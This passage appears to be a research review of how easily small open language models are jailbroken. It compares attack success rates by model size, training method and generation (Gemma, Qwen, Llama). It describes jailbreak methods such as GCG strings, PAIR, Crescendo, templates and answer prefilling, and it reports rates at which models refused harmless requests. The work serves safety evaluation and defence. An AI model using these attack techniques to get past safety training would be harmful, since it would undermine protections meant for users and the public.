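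The results by hazard category are another reason to report each gap with its baseline. Violent crime had the largest gap because the models answered only 1.56 per cent of these requests when asked plainly, but 16.67 per cent under attack. Sexual content had a negative gap, with the rate falling from 20.31 per cent to 17.67 per cent under attack, but that was still slightly higher than the rate for violent crime.

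### Moving one model between the groups

The 21-point figure depends on whether Gemma 4 31B is classed as small or large. MLCommons counts models of up to 31 billion parameters as small but lists this one as large. Its exact parameter count may be slightly over the limit. Even so, the model runs on a single workstation card when compressed, and most definitions of a small open model that extend to around this size would include it.

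Gemma 4 31B had a negative gap. If *g* is its gap in points, adding it to the three small models changes their mean to

(3 × 21 + *g*) / 4 = 15.75 + *g*/4

Because *g* is below zero, the new mean is below 15.75 points, at least a quarter less than the published figure. If *g* were −5, the mean would be 14.5.

The small models would still very probably have the larger mean gap. Without Gemma 4 31B, the four remaining large models would average about −0.6 − *g*/4, where *g* is Gemma 4 31B's gap. The two groups' mean gaps would be equal only if *g* were about −33. That would require Gemma 4 31B to have given unsafe answers to at least a third of the plain requests, three times the average of the eight models.

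The finding rests on only three or four models, and MLCommons calls it tentative. The team used one of the three, Qwen2.5 7B, to generate the prompts for one attack and to choose the settings of the others, so the attacks may suit it unusually well. They discovered the overlap in prompt generation only after running the tests, and they acknowledge that the model's gap may be too high. Qwen2.5 7B is also older than the large models, which could explain some of the difference.

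### The judge's error rates

MLCommons checked its judge, a set of language models working together, against 859 answers that people had labelled. The judge passed 16.4 per cent of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe answers as harmful. For the 2025 benchmark, the corresponding figures were 17.1 and 29.7 per cent. The human labels have limits too, because only one person labelled each answer after the first 40. Nine people labelled those 40, with good agreement on the final verdict.

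The judge's error rates on the labelled sample cannot hold for the whole benchmark. If the judge had flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers on the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would have had an unsafe rate of 37.9 per cent, but the measured averages were 11.08 and 18.65 per cent. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of the benchmark's safe answers. One likely reason is that the benchmark drew more plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

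As a result, nobody can use the published error rates to correct the gaps, or even to tell whether they are too large or too small. A judge with the same error rates on plain and jailbroken requests would make a gap look smaller than it is, but one that raised more false alarms on the odd answers that jailbreaks produce could make it look larger. The 21-point figure is reasonable evidence that these three models lost more safety under attack than most of the larger ones, but a poor estimate of how much more.

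### Size, training data and capability

Attack success rates (ASR) vary so widely among Wang and colleagues' 59 models that something other than being small must matter. The team compared each model's ASR with its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if two rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. A positive correlation with size, for example, means that larger models tended to be easier to break.

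| | Plain questions | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.21 | +0.50 | +0.41 | +0.11 |
| Amount of training text | −0.49 | +0.15 | +0.14 | −0.24 |
| MMLU score | −0.71 | +0.55 | +0.54 | −0.33 |

SimpleAdaptive combines a long handwritten template with a string found by computer search. Like Crescendo, it works only on models that can follow a complicated prompt.

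Model size had almost no correlation with average ASR, partly because the correlation ran in opposite directions for different attacks. Larger models were slightly better at refusing harmful questions asked plainly, though this could be chance, and were clearly more vulnerable to SimpleAdaptive and Crescendo. The pattern is stronger for MMLU scores. A more capable small model recognises a harmful question more often, but it is also better at following prompts that disguise one. Models trained on more text refused plain questions more often, but were not clearly more or less vulnerable to the two elaborate attacks.

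Results for two Phi-3 models fit this account. On three attacks that use long prompts or conversations, the average attack success rate was 23 per cent for the model that can read prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens and 37 per cent for the one that can read up to about 128,000.

These correlations do not establish a cause. The 59 models are also not fully independent, since 12 are versions of Qwen and seven are versions of TinyLlama, and models in a family share much of their training. Controlled tests of size are better evidence on whether size itself makes a model harder to jailbreak.

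### Training choices

Wang and colleagues held more things constant by comparing versions of the same model. MiniCPM 2B answered 18.6 per cent of plain harmful questions after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 45.7 per cent when it also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Against Danube 1.8B, the SimpleAdaptive attack succeeded 38.6 per cent of the time without DPO and 70.0 per cent with it. The models with DPO often began by refusing and then complied later in the same answer. There were exceptions, such as the second-generation Danube model, which resisted the Crescendo attack better with DPO than without it.

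Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, had the largest effects, both good and bad. DeepSeek trained two small Qwen models on the reasoning of its R1 model. The 1.5-billion-parameter version answered 27.1 per cent of plain harmful questions, and the 7-billion-parameter version answered 51.4 per cent. In nearly all of their reasoning, the models began by working out how to do what the question asked and showed no sign of noticing the harm.

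Two other models of 1.5 billion parameters, STAR1 and RealSafe, learned from the same family of teachers, but their training examples included reasoning about safety. On average, the 12 attacks succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time against STAR1 and 1.6 per cent against RealSafe, far less often than against any of the 59 models in the main test. A model of this size can evidently learn to resist these attacks. But Wang and colleagues do not report how often the two models refuse harmless requests, and a model that refuses too much would also score well.

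People usually run small models in compressed (quantised) form. In these tests, three methods of quantising Qwen2.5 models slightly lowered the attack success rate, and the best cut it by 15.9 per cent. The team suggest that compression removes some of the fine detail that machine-optimised attacks exploit, but they did not test that explanation.

### Five lightweight defences

Wang and colleagues also tried five defences that need little computing. They tested the first four on all 59 models, against every attack except Crescendo:

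- **A perplexity filter** blocks prompts that contain improbable runs of text. It cut the success of GCG, which adds a machine-optimised string, to nearly zero. It had almost no effect on PAIR or on persuasion, because their prompts read like ordinary writing.
- **Llama Guard 3-1B** is a small model from Meta that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It roughly halved the ASR of most attacks but lowered SimpleAdaptive's by only 2 per cent.
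- **Retokenisation** splits the words of a prompt into unusual pieces before the model reads them. It brought the average ASR of most attacks down to around 20 per cent, partly by confusing the model. One model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless answer about nothing in particular. The same thing could happen to an innocent question.
- **A self-reminder** adds instructions to behave responsibly before and after the request. It lowered the ASR of an attack by 16 per cent at most. It helped mainly in families that were already fairly robust, and MobileLLaMA models did slightly worse with it.

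The fifth defence, R2D2, trains the model itself to refuse a constantly updated set of jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues designed it to generate these with GCG, but Wang and colleagues used SimpleAdaptive instead. On three of the weakest models, this version cut the average ASR from 58 to 10 per cent. SimpleAdaptive and most attacks that resemble it stopped working altogether. PAIR still succeeded 21 per cent of the time and persuasion 19 per cent, while Crescendo worked about as well as before.

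R2D2 was the most effective of the five defenses on average, and it is the only one built into the weights that people download. It failed against Crescendo, and Mazeika and colleagues' version had the same problem with attacks unlike GCG.

### EASE

Teaching a model to reason about whether a request is harmful might protect it against a wider range of jailbreaks, but the model then tends to reason about harmless questions too, which makes it slow on a phone. *EASE*, a 2026 conference paper by Shi, Wang and colleagues, describes a way to train a small model to reason only when it needs to.

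In the first stage, a larger teacher model receives a harmful request with the relevant safety policy, and writes its reasoning and a final answer. Another model removes any examples in which the teacher gave a harmful answer. The small model then trains on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, but not the policy, so it has to learn to apply the rules without seeing them.

In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, models built for step-by-step reasoning were better teachers than ordinary ones. The best was a 14-billion-parameter model, which beat the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues think the student could not follow DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak, since it sometimes answered harmful requests itself.

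The second stage teaches the model when to reason. The team ran 10,000 jailbreak prompts on the original small model, which had only ordinary refusal training, and picked 1,500 that got past it. They trained the new model to reason about prompts like these, but to answer or refuse without reasoning first when given ordinary tasks (1,750 examples) or plain harmful requests (1,000 examples).

Shi and colleagues applied the method to two Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and to Llama 3.2 3B. It lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 17 per cent compared with ordinary refusal training, and cut the extra computing by up to 90 per cent compared with a model that reasons about every request. The gain in robustness is moderate, but the saving could make models trained this way practical on phones, where reasoning before every reply would be too slow for many uses.

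## Whether model size itself protects

Parameter count had almost no correlation with average attack success rate (ASR) across the 59 small models Wang and colleagues studied. But the models differ in many ways besides size, so differences in training could hide a real effect. Larger models could plausibly be either more or less resistant to jailbreaks.

### Why smaller models might be weaker

The argument that small models are weak because they are small has three steps:

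1. A smaller model understands text less well, so it more often misses the harm in a disguised request.
2. A smaller model has fewer parameters to divide between refusing and everything else it has to learn, so it learns to refuse less thoroughly.
3. The same jailbreaks therefore work more often on a smaller model, even if its developer took equal care over safety.

Some evidence for the first step comes from inside the models. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, recorded two models' internal activations on 120 paired examples of refusing and complying, and measured the separation between the two groups with Cohen's *d*, the difference between their averages divided by their spread. On plain requests, *d* was 6.78 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 1.58 for Qwen2.5 0.5B. When jailbreak templates surrounded the requests, *d* fell to 3.97 and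 0.36, leaving refusing and complying almost indistinguishable inside the smaller model. But the two models come from different developers, so their training could also explain the difference.

The second step is harder to test. STAR1 and RealSafe were trained on examples of safety reasoning, and their robustness suggests that a 1.5-billion-parameter model is large enough to learn strong refusals.

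The third step also requires a jailbreak to work equally well on models of every size once they fail to recognise the harm. This is doubtful because many jailbreaks depend on the model's abilities.

### Why larger models might be easier to exploit

A complicated jailbreak works only if the model can follow it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the less capable Haiku 4.5 could not. A harmful request written in one of those ciphers will not work on Haiku, however weak its refusals are.

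Some attacks work better on larger models. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) reports this for an attack that exploits a model's reasoning, and *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) reports it for one that manipulates the conversation's context. Both papers test attacks they introduce, and an attack designed to exploit a model's strengths will naturally work better on stronger models.

Both arguments could be right. If models learn to follow elaborate prompts at a smaller size than they learn to recognize the harmful requests in them, medium-sized models would be the most vulnerable. *JailBound* (2026) reports this pattern for its own attack, which succeeded more often on Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 12B than on the smaller and larger models the paper tested from each series.

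One result fits neither argument well. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) attacked DeepSeek models with GCG, and the attack success rate rose from 33 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 55 per cent at 32 billion. GCG's machine-optimised string usually contains no instructions to follow, so better comprehension does not obviously explain the increase.

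### Comparisons within families

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from six families against four attacks. They found no correlation between size and robustness within families, although earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. Robustness differed greatly between families, and the team concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

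The one exception was requests for copyrighted text, which succeeded more often on the largest models, probably because the smaller ones could not reproduce the text. Ability mattered less on other requests, because HarmBench counts a model's attempt to comply as a successful attack even if the model does the task badly. The models in this comparison are now several generations old, and none had fewer than 7 billion parameters.

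Pal sent each of several smaller models 400 plain harmful requests, then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates, and found a steep decline with size.

| Model | Plain requests | With templates | With templates, minus incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
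| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |

The largest drops, between models with 7 and 72 billion parameters and between models with 3 and 70 billion, are the least reliable evidence about size because Pal ran the small and large models differently. He ran the small ones himself, compressed to 4 bits, and reached the large ones through a hosting service, which used its own settings and may have added filters.

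The comparison between Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B avoids this problem, because Pal ran both in the same way. The larger model's ASR was almost 20 points lower. However, 31 per cent of the smaller model's replies were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, compared with 12 per cent of the larger model's, and the judge may have counted some of these as harmful. The last column subtracts all of them from the ASR, which Pal intends as a harsh test, and leaves the two models less than a point apart. The true difference is probably between 1 and 20 points, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

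Pal's figures also show where the larger models' advantage comes from. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*). Let *p*₁ be the rate on plain requests and *p*₂ the rate with templates. The shift in log-odds is

*s* = ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)) − ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁))

Templates increased the log-odds of success by 2.90 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.06 for Qwen2.5 72B. Across all twelve models in the study, the increase ranged from 1.7 to 2.9, which multiplied the odds by about 6 to 18. The average increase was slightly larger for small models (2.33 compared with 2.00), but that difference nearly disappears if the judge wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless answers. Templates therefore multiplied the odds by roughly the same factor at every size, and the larger models remained safer mainly because they had answered fewer plain requests.

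Two of Pal's models do not follow the trend. Phi-3.5-mini had an ASR of 25.4 per cent with templates, less than half that of the similar-sized Llama 3.2 3B. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time, reached 41.0 per cent.

### The same training at three sizes

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, came closer to isolating the effect of size than comparisons within model families do. They gave the same safety training to base models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, all pre-trained on the same mix of data. They ended up with twelve models of each size and sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

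The models failed to refuse 78.4 per cent of the time at 150 million parameters, 70.3 per cent at 300 million and 49.1 per cent at 1 billion. This is the best evidence that size itself matters, but these models are smaller than most people would choose to run, even on a phone. Useless answers also count as failures, because the test measured refusal and not harm. The judge also missed many refusals. Correcting for this in a larger set of 1-billion-parameter models lowered the average failure rate from 52.8 to 27.8 per cent, and the correction could differ by size.

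That larger set covered 25 mixes of pre-training data. The average rate of non-refusal ranged from 46.4 per cent for one mix to 66.4 per cent for another, so the worst 1-billion-parameter models were almost as vulnerable as the 300-million-parameter models in the size comparison. Chang and colleagues calculate that randomness in training typically moves a single model's rate about 3.4 points from the average for its data mix. Most family comparisons have only one model of each size, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance rather than size.

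### Size and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covered a far wider range of sizes by turning language models into classifiers that choose between two labels, such as spam and not spam. No judge is then needed to decide whether an attack worked. Even very small models can do many such tasks well, which makes it easier to separate robustness from ability.

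The team tested Pythia research models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The six tasks were to detect spam, tell whether a film review was positive, judge answers for helpfulness, judge them for harmlessness, check whether two passwords matched and compare the lengths of two words. The team tested Qwen2.5 on only the first four. GCG and two other attacks added a short string to the text, and an attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify an example it had classified correctly before.

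Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On the film review task, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word length task. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed.

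The team then attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Here, each larger model was more robust than the one before. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat versions had gone through safety training, which benefits larger models more.

Their experiments with adversarial training support that explanation. In each round, they attacked the current version of a classifier, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, so they learned more from each example. They still needed more compute overall, because each round uses more compute on a larger model.

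This supports a weaker version of the claim that small models have less capacity for safety. Small models learned more slowly, but with enough rounds of training, models of every size reached an attack success rate below 5 per cent. Larger models that started out more robust remained so, but the gap did not widen.

Size also helped when the attack changed slightly. The team trained models against attack strings at the end of the text, then tested them with the strings inserted 90 per cent of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, models of every size did badly.

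Howe and colleagues also compared the computing that attackers and defenders need. Let *D* be the computing spent on adversarial training and *A* the computing that an attack needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time. For each model size, the results roughly follow

*A* = *c* × *D*^β, with β below 1

If β is 0.5, doubling *D* multiplies *A* by only about 1.4, so an attacker who also doubles their spending gains on the defender. Attackers gained in this way at every model size studied, but the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would cost more than defending it. Nobody has shown that it does continue, or that the same curve holds for chat models facing jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

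### How much of the extra cost is resistance

Attacking a larger model takes more computing partly because running it does. Figures from *Risk Under Pressure*, in which Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5, can be used to estimate how much of the increase comes from running the model. Part of the study used the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. The table gives the computing needed to succeed on half of the requests, in trillions of arithmetic operations per request, and the attack success rate (ASR) after ten steps.

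| Attack | Computing, 0.5B | Computing, 7B | Increase | ASR, 0.5B | ASR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 24.3 | 482.0 | 19.8 times | 98% | 67% |
| PAIR | 18.2 | 48.3 | 2.7 times | 99% | 94% |
| Fixed templates | 8.5 | 23.2 | 2.7 times | 100% | 93% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against GCG but little against templates. To see how much of the 19.8-fold increase is resistance, it helps to look at how they count computing. Reading or writing *L* tokens with a model of *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* operations. In each step, GCG does the equivalent of 131 passes through the target model to improve its string, then gets an answer. A template needs only the answer. Both attacks also pay for a judge, which costs the same whichever model is under attack:

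GCG step = 131 × 2*N* × (length of prompt) + 2*N* × (length of answer) + judge

Template step = 2*N* × (length of answer) + judge

The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so nearly all of the compute GCG uses per step rises 14-fold even if the model is no harder to jailbreak. Dividing the overall 19.8-fold increase in compute by 14 leaves a 1.4-fold increase. The number of steps probably rose somewhat more than that, because the judge's compute does not rise with the size of the target.

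How much greater depends on how much compute the judge uses, and the published figures do not agree. The paper describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads around 2,000 tokens per answer, which would take about 32 trillion operations, but the whole template attack on the smallest model took 8.5 trillion. If that total includes at least one judged answer, the judge cannot have used more than about 8 trillion operations per step.

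With typical lengths of 100 tokens for the prompt and 250 for the answer, a GCG step takes about 21 trillion operations on the smaller model and 195 trillion on the larger one. With this 9-fold difference per step, GCG would have needed 2.2 times as many steps on the larger model. The true ratio of steps is therefore between 1.4 and 2.2, far below 20.

The same calculation for templates gives up to about twice as many tries. The contrast between 19.8 and 2.7 therefore comes mostly from how compute is counted. Running the target takes most of the compute in GCG, while running the judge takes most of it in a template attack. The success rates after ten steps are a better guide to the difference between the attacks. On the larger model, GCG failed on a third of the requests and templates failed on 7 per cent.

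Counting the steps an attack needs avoids this problem. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that its own attack needed an average of 2 rounds against the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 56 against the one with 32 billion. But Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 classifiers without safety training took similar numbers of steps to attack at different sizes. The larger chat models' extra resistance may therefore come from the combination of size and safety training, as the StrongREJECT results also suggest.

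### Why seven models cannot settle it

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) compared seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They sent each model 50 plain requests and 200 jailbreaks of four kinds. Their main measure counts answers that a judge model rated harmful or partly harmful.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
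|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 2.8% |

The rank correlation between size and this measure was −0.64, so larger models tended to be harder to jailbreak. The *p*-value was 0.12, meaning a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 12 per cent of the time if size had no effect. Niloy and Rahaman correctly conclude that size did not significantly predict robustness in their test, but this is not evidence that size has no effect.

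With only seven models, the correlation had to be about −0.75 or stronger to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the test can detect only very strong relationships. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.94 to +0.22, which includes both a very strong protective effect and a slight harmful one. Using more prompts would not help much, because the comparison is between models. Detecting a true correlation of −0.64 four times out of five would take about 17 independent models, and detecting one of −0.3 would take about 85.

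The result also depends heavily on individual models and on what counts as success. Without the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the correlation weakens to −0.50. If only fully harmful answers count, the correlation becomes positive (+0.32). Niloy and Rahaman did not check the judge against human labels, and the judge, Phi-4, was also one of the seven models compared.

Even a significant correlation would not have isolated the effect of size, because the models come from five developers. Mistral gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 46 per cent of the plain requests, while none of the others exceeded 4 per cent. Mistral has almost the same number of parameters as most of the others, so its weakness must come mainly from something other than size.

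### Size compared with training

Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. The table compares the effect of size with the effect of training. The first change is from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B. The second is from Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning to the same model after preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All figures are ASRs after ten steps on JailbreakBench.

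| Attack | 14 times as many parameters | Two further training stages |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% → 67% | 34% → 58% |
| PAIR | 99% → 94% | 40% → 78% |
| Fixed templates | 100% → 93% | 51% → 88% |

Under PAIR and templates, which need only prompts, the later training stages increased the ASR by nearly 40 points, while the larger size reduced it by at most 7. Size made the bigger difference only under GCG. The comparison is rough because the two families started from very different levels, but it agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that preference training often weakens small models' refusals.

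Size probably explains part of the weakness of the very smallest models, and it affects how much a developer gains from each example of safety training. It does not explain why models of similar size differ by tens of points. More or better safety training can also close much of the gap between small and larger models, at least against attacks like those in the training data. So if a 4-billion-parameter model is much easier to jailbreak than a frontier system, size is a poor default explanation. How much safety work each developer did may matter more.

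## Whether newer small models are harder to jailbreak

If training matters more than size, a small model can become safer without getting larger, and each new generation gives its developer a chance to improve the training. A generation is one release in a model family, such as Gemma 3 or Gemma 4.

Any comparison by attack success rate (ASR) should use the same requests and the same judge for every model. A fair comparison of model generations should also use models of the same size and put equal effort into attacking each one. Replaying a fixed list of old jailbreaks favours newer models, whose developers may have trained against that list, so researchers should search for new attacks on each generation. No study described below meets every condition, but they fall short in different ways.

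### Four generations of Gemma

The most direct test is Mitra's *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (June 2026). A revised version, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (November 2026), has much lower figures.

Mitra ran the same automated attack search on one model from each generation of Google's Gemma. Every attack combined one of HarmBench's 400 text requests with one of six strategies, such as role play or a claim of authority, and one of six encodings, or ways of writing the text, including ordinary English. The search kept the best attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and harm category, and made new attacks by altering and recombining these. Each run had 200 rounds of 50 attacks. Mitra ran the search three times on each model with different random seeds, which shows how much the result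 depends on luck. Mitra also sent each model the 400 requests unmodified.

| Model | Unmodified requests | After attack search | After attack search, first version of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 had a higher attack success rate than both Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. Gemma 4 had the lowest average rate, but on unmodified requests it did about as well as the first Gemma from two years earlier.

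The two versions of the paper define a successful jailbreak differently. In both, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged whether each answer was a refusal, whether it was harmful and whether it was relevant. The first version counted every answer that was not a refusal, even if it was harmless. The revised version also requires the answer to be harmful, which cut the success rates by a factor of two to three. The order of the four models stayed the same, but the difference between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, which the first version had reported as a statistically significant improvement, shrank from 14 points to 2.

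Gemma 3's weakness seems to lie mainly in how it handles plain requests. The attack search multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 5 for Gemma 1, 4 for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and 3 for Gemma 4. It therefore had no more effect on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2, but Gemma 3 already gave harmful answers to plain requests at twice Gemma 2's rate. These multipliers are rough because the attack search covers harm categories more evenly than the 400 requests do.

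Some categories improved far more than others. Under the revised criterion, cybercrime was the main weakness of the first three generations, but that weakness nearly disappeared in Gemma 4. The ASR for misinformation was still 52.8 per cent in Gemma 4. In the first version's figures, which count all non-refusals, misinformation rose from 29 per cent for Gemma 2 to 99 per cent for Gemma 3, while harassment rose only from 22 to 29 per cent.

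Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disturbed its earlier safety training on text. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so any such damage is avoidable. Changes to the training data or to preference training could equally explain the result. A more capable model may also give the attack search more to exploit. Only Google has the training details needed to decide between these explanations.

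### Old attacks on new models

Mitra also replayed the attacks found for each generation on the other three. In the revised results, between 1.4 and 7.9 per cent of them produced a harmful answer, and on Gemma 4 the range was 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. The first version, which counted non-refusals as successes, had reported 44 to 46 per cent for attacks replayed on Gemma 3 and 14 to 18 per cent for Gemma 4. That method inflated the transfer rates by a factor of 6 to 16, far more than the main results. Many replayed attacks evidently avoided a refusal but got an answer that was no use to an attacker.

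The low transfer rates are weak evidence that Google fixed particular vulnerabilities, because attacks found on newer models also mostly failed on older ones. This suggests that the search finds prompts suited to one model. On Gemma 4, replayed attacks succeeded less often than unmodified requests, which got harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time. The failure of old prompts gives little protection, because an attacker can run a new search on a new small model at home.

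Transfer may also be higher for other attacks and model families. *REPRO* (2026) describes attacks found on xAI's Grok-2 that often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, although the paper did not measure how often. Failure First, a small testing project, first reported in *New Models, Same Vulnerabilities* that Gemma 4 was no improvement over Gemma 3, then corrected this after testing ten types of attack. It found that Gemma 4 was better at resisting attacks that escalate in a structured way, such as stories within stories, but no better at resisting older, well-known jailbreaks.

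### How far to trust the Gemma result

The largest flaw in the comparison is that the models also grew in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters over the four generations. The increase in size cannot easily explain why Gemma 3 did worse than the smaller Gemma 2, but it could explain part of Gemma 4's improvement. Gemma 3 also comes in a 27-billion-parameter version, and comparing that with Gemma 4 31B would largely remove the problem.

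Three runs per model are also too few to establish significance. If two models were equally robust, there would still be a one-in-four chance that one of them did worse in all three paired runs. The first version reported a *p*-value of 0.030 for the difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but the revised version calls the result directional only. Gemma 2's ASR varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. The unmodified requests are firmer evidence that Gemma 3 was worse, because there are 400 of them. The difference on those requests was 6.1 points, about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

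The judge's errors are harder to rule out. Mitra had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters check 52 answers. The two judges agreed on 96 per cent of refusals, but their agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The smaller judge had flagged all of the copyright answers as harmful, while the larger one flagged only half. The smaller judge also guided the attack search, so the search may have favoured prompts whose answers that judge tended to mislabel.

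The study provides good evidence that one Gemma release was less robust than the one before it. The evidence that Gemma 4 is the most robust of the four is weaker, because Gemma 4 is also by far the largest.

### Llama and Qwen on plain requests

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, a May 2026 audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, avoids most of the size problem by comparing three generations each of Llama and Qwen, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The audit measured how often each model answered harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The table shows the results on OR-Bench, a collection of 655 harmful requests and about 80,000 harmless ones that look suspicious.

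| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that behaviour is more stable within a model family than between families. They base this mainly on ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about minority groups, where every Llama and Qwen model in the comparison gave unsafe answers to at most about 0.1 per cent of harmful prompts. Those rates were already so low that newer models could hardly improve on them. On OR-Bench, Qwen2 answered far fewer harmful requests than Qwen1.5, and Llama 3.1 refused a third as many harmless requests as Llama 3, with no clear increase in harmful answers. Even on ToxiGen, the share of harmless prompts that Llama refused rose from 6.6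 per cent with Llama 2 to 17.1 per cent with Llama 3, then fell to 8.6 per cent with Llama 3.1.

The rate of unsafe answers varied more between judges than between Llama generations. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.11 per cent of harmful prompts according to one judge and 1.12 per cent according to another.

The audit used no jailbreaks, so its unsafe rates are weak evidence of jailbreak resistance. Llama 2 7B, for example, answered none of OR-Bench's harmful requests but was vulnerable to jailbreaks in the HarmBench study.

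### Newer releases under attack

Better evidence of progress comes from two Qwen models of the same size. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, and the reasoning version that Alibaba released in July. Both have 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and both were tested with the same attacks and judge.

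When the attacker added misleading reasoning to the end of the prompt, the ASR was 16.8 per cent for the April model and 2.0 per cent for the July one. When the attacker wrote the same kind of text into the start of the model's own answer, the ASR was 35.0 and 15.2 per cent. Anyone running an open model can use this second attack, but only some commercial services allow it. These figures also count harmful reasoning that ends in a refusal. For final answers alone, the second attack's ASR was 13.7 and 8.4 per cent, a smaller improvement. The judge was another Qwen model, which could have affected the results, although it judged both models.

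The model improved within three months without extra parameters, so the improvement must come from training. But the July release also included a version that answers without reasoning first, which Li and colleagues found considerably less safe than the reasoning version. With Mistral's Ministral 3 14B, the reasoning version was the less safe of the two. A single release can therefore include one model that is safer than its predecessor and another that is less safe.

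Mistral's models also improved over a longer period. The ASR of Ministral 3 14B, from December 2025, was 40.2 per cent lower than that of Mistral's older 7-billion-parameter model. The newer model is also twice the size, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison uses each model's worst result on each set of requests, including attacks that write the start of the answer, so it does not show how much Mistral's models improved against ordinary jailbreak prompts.

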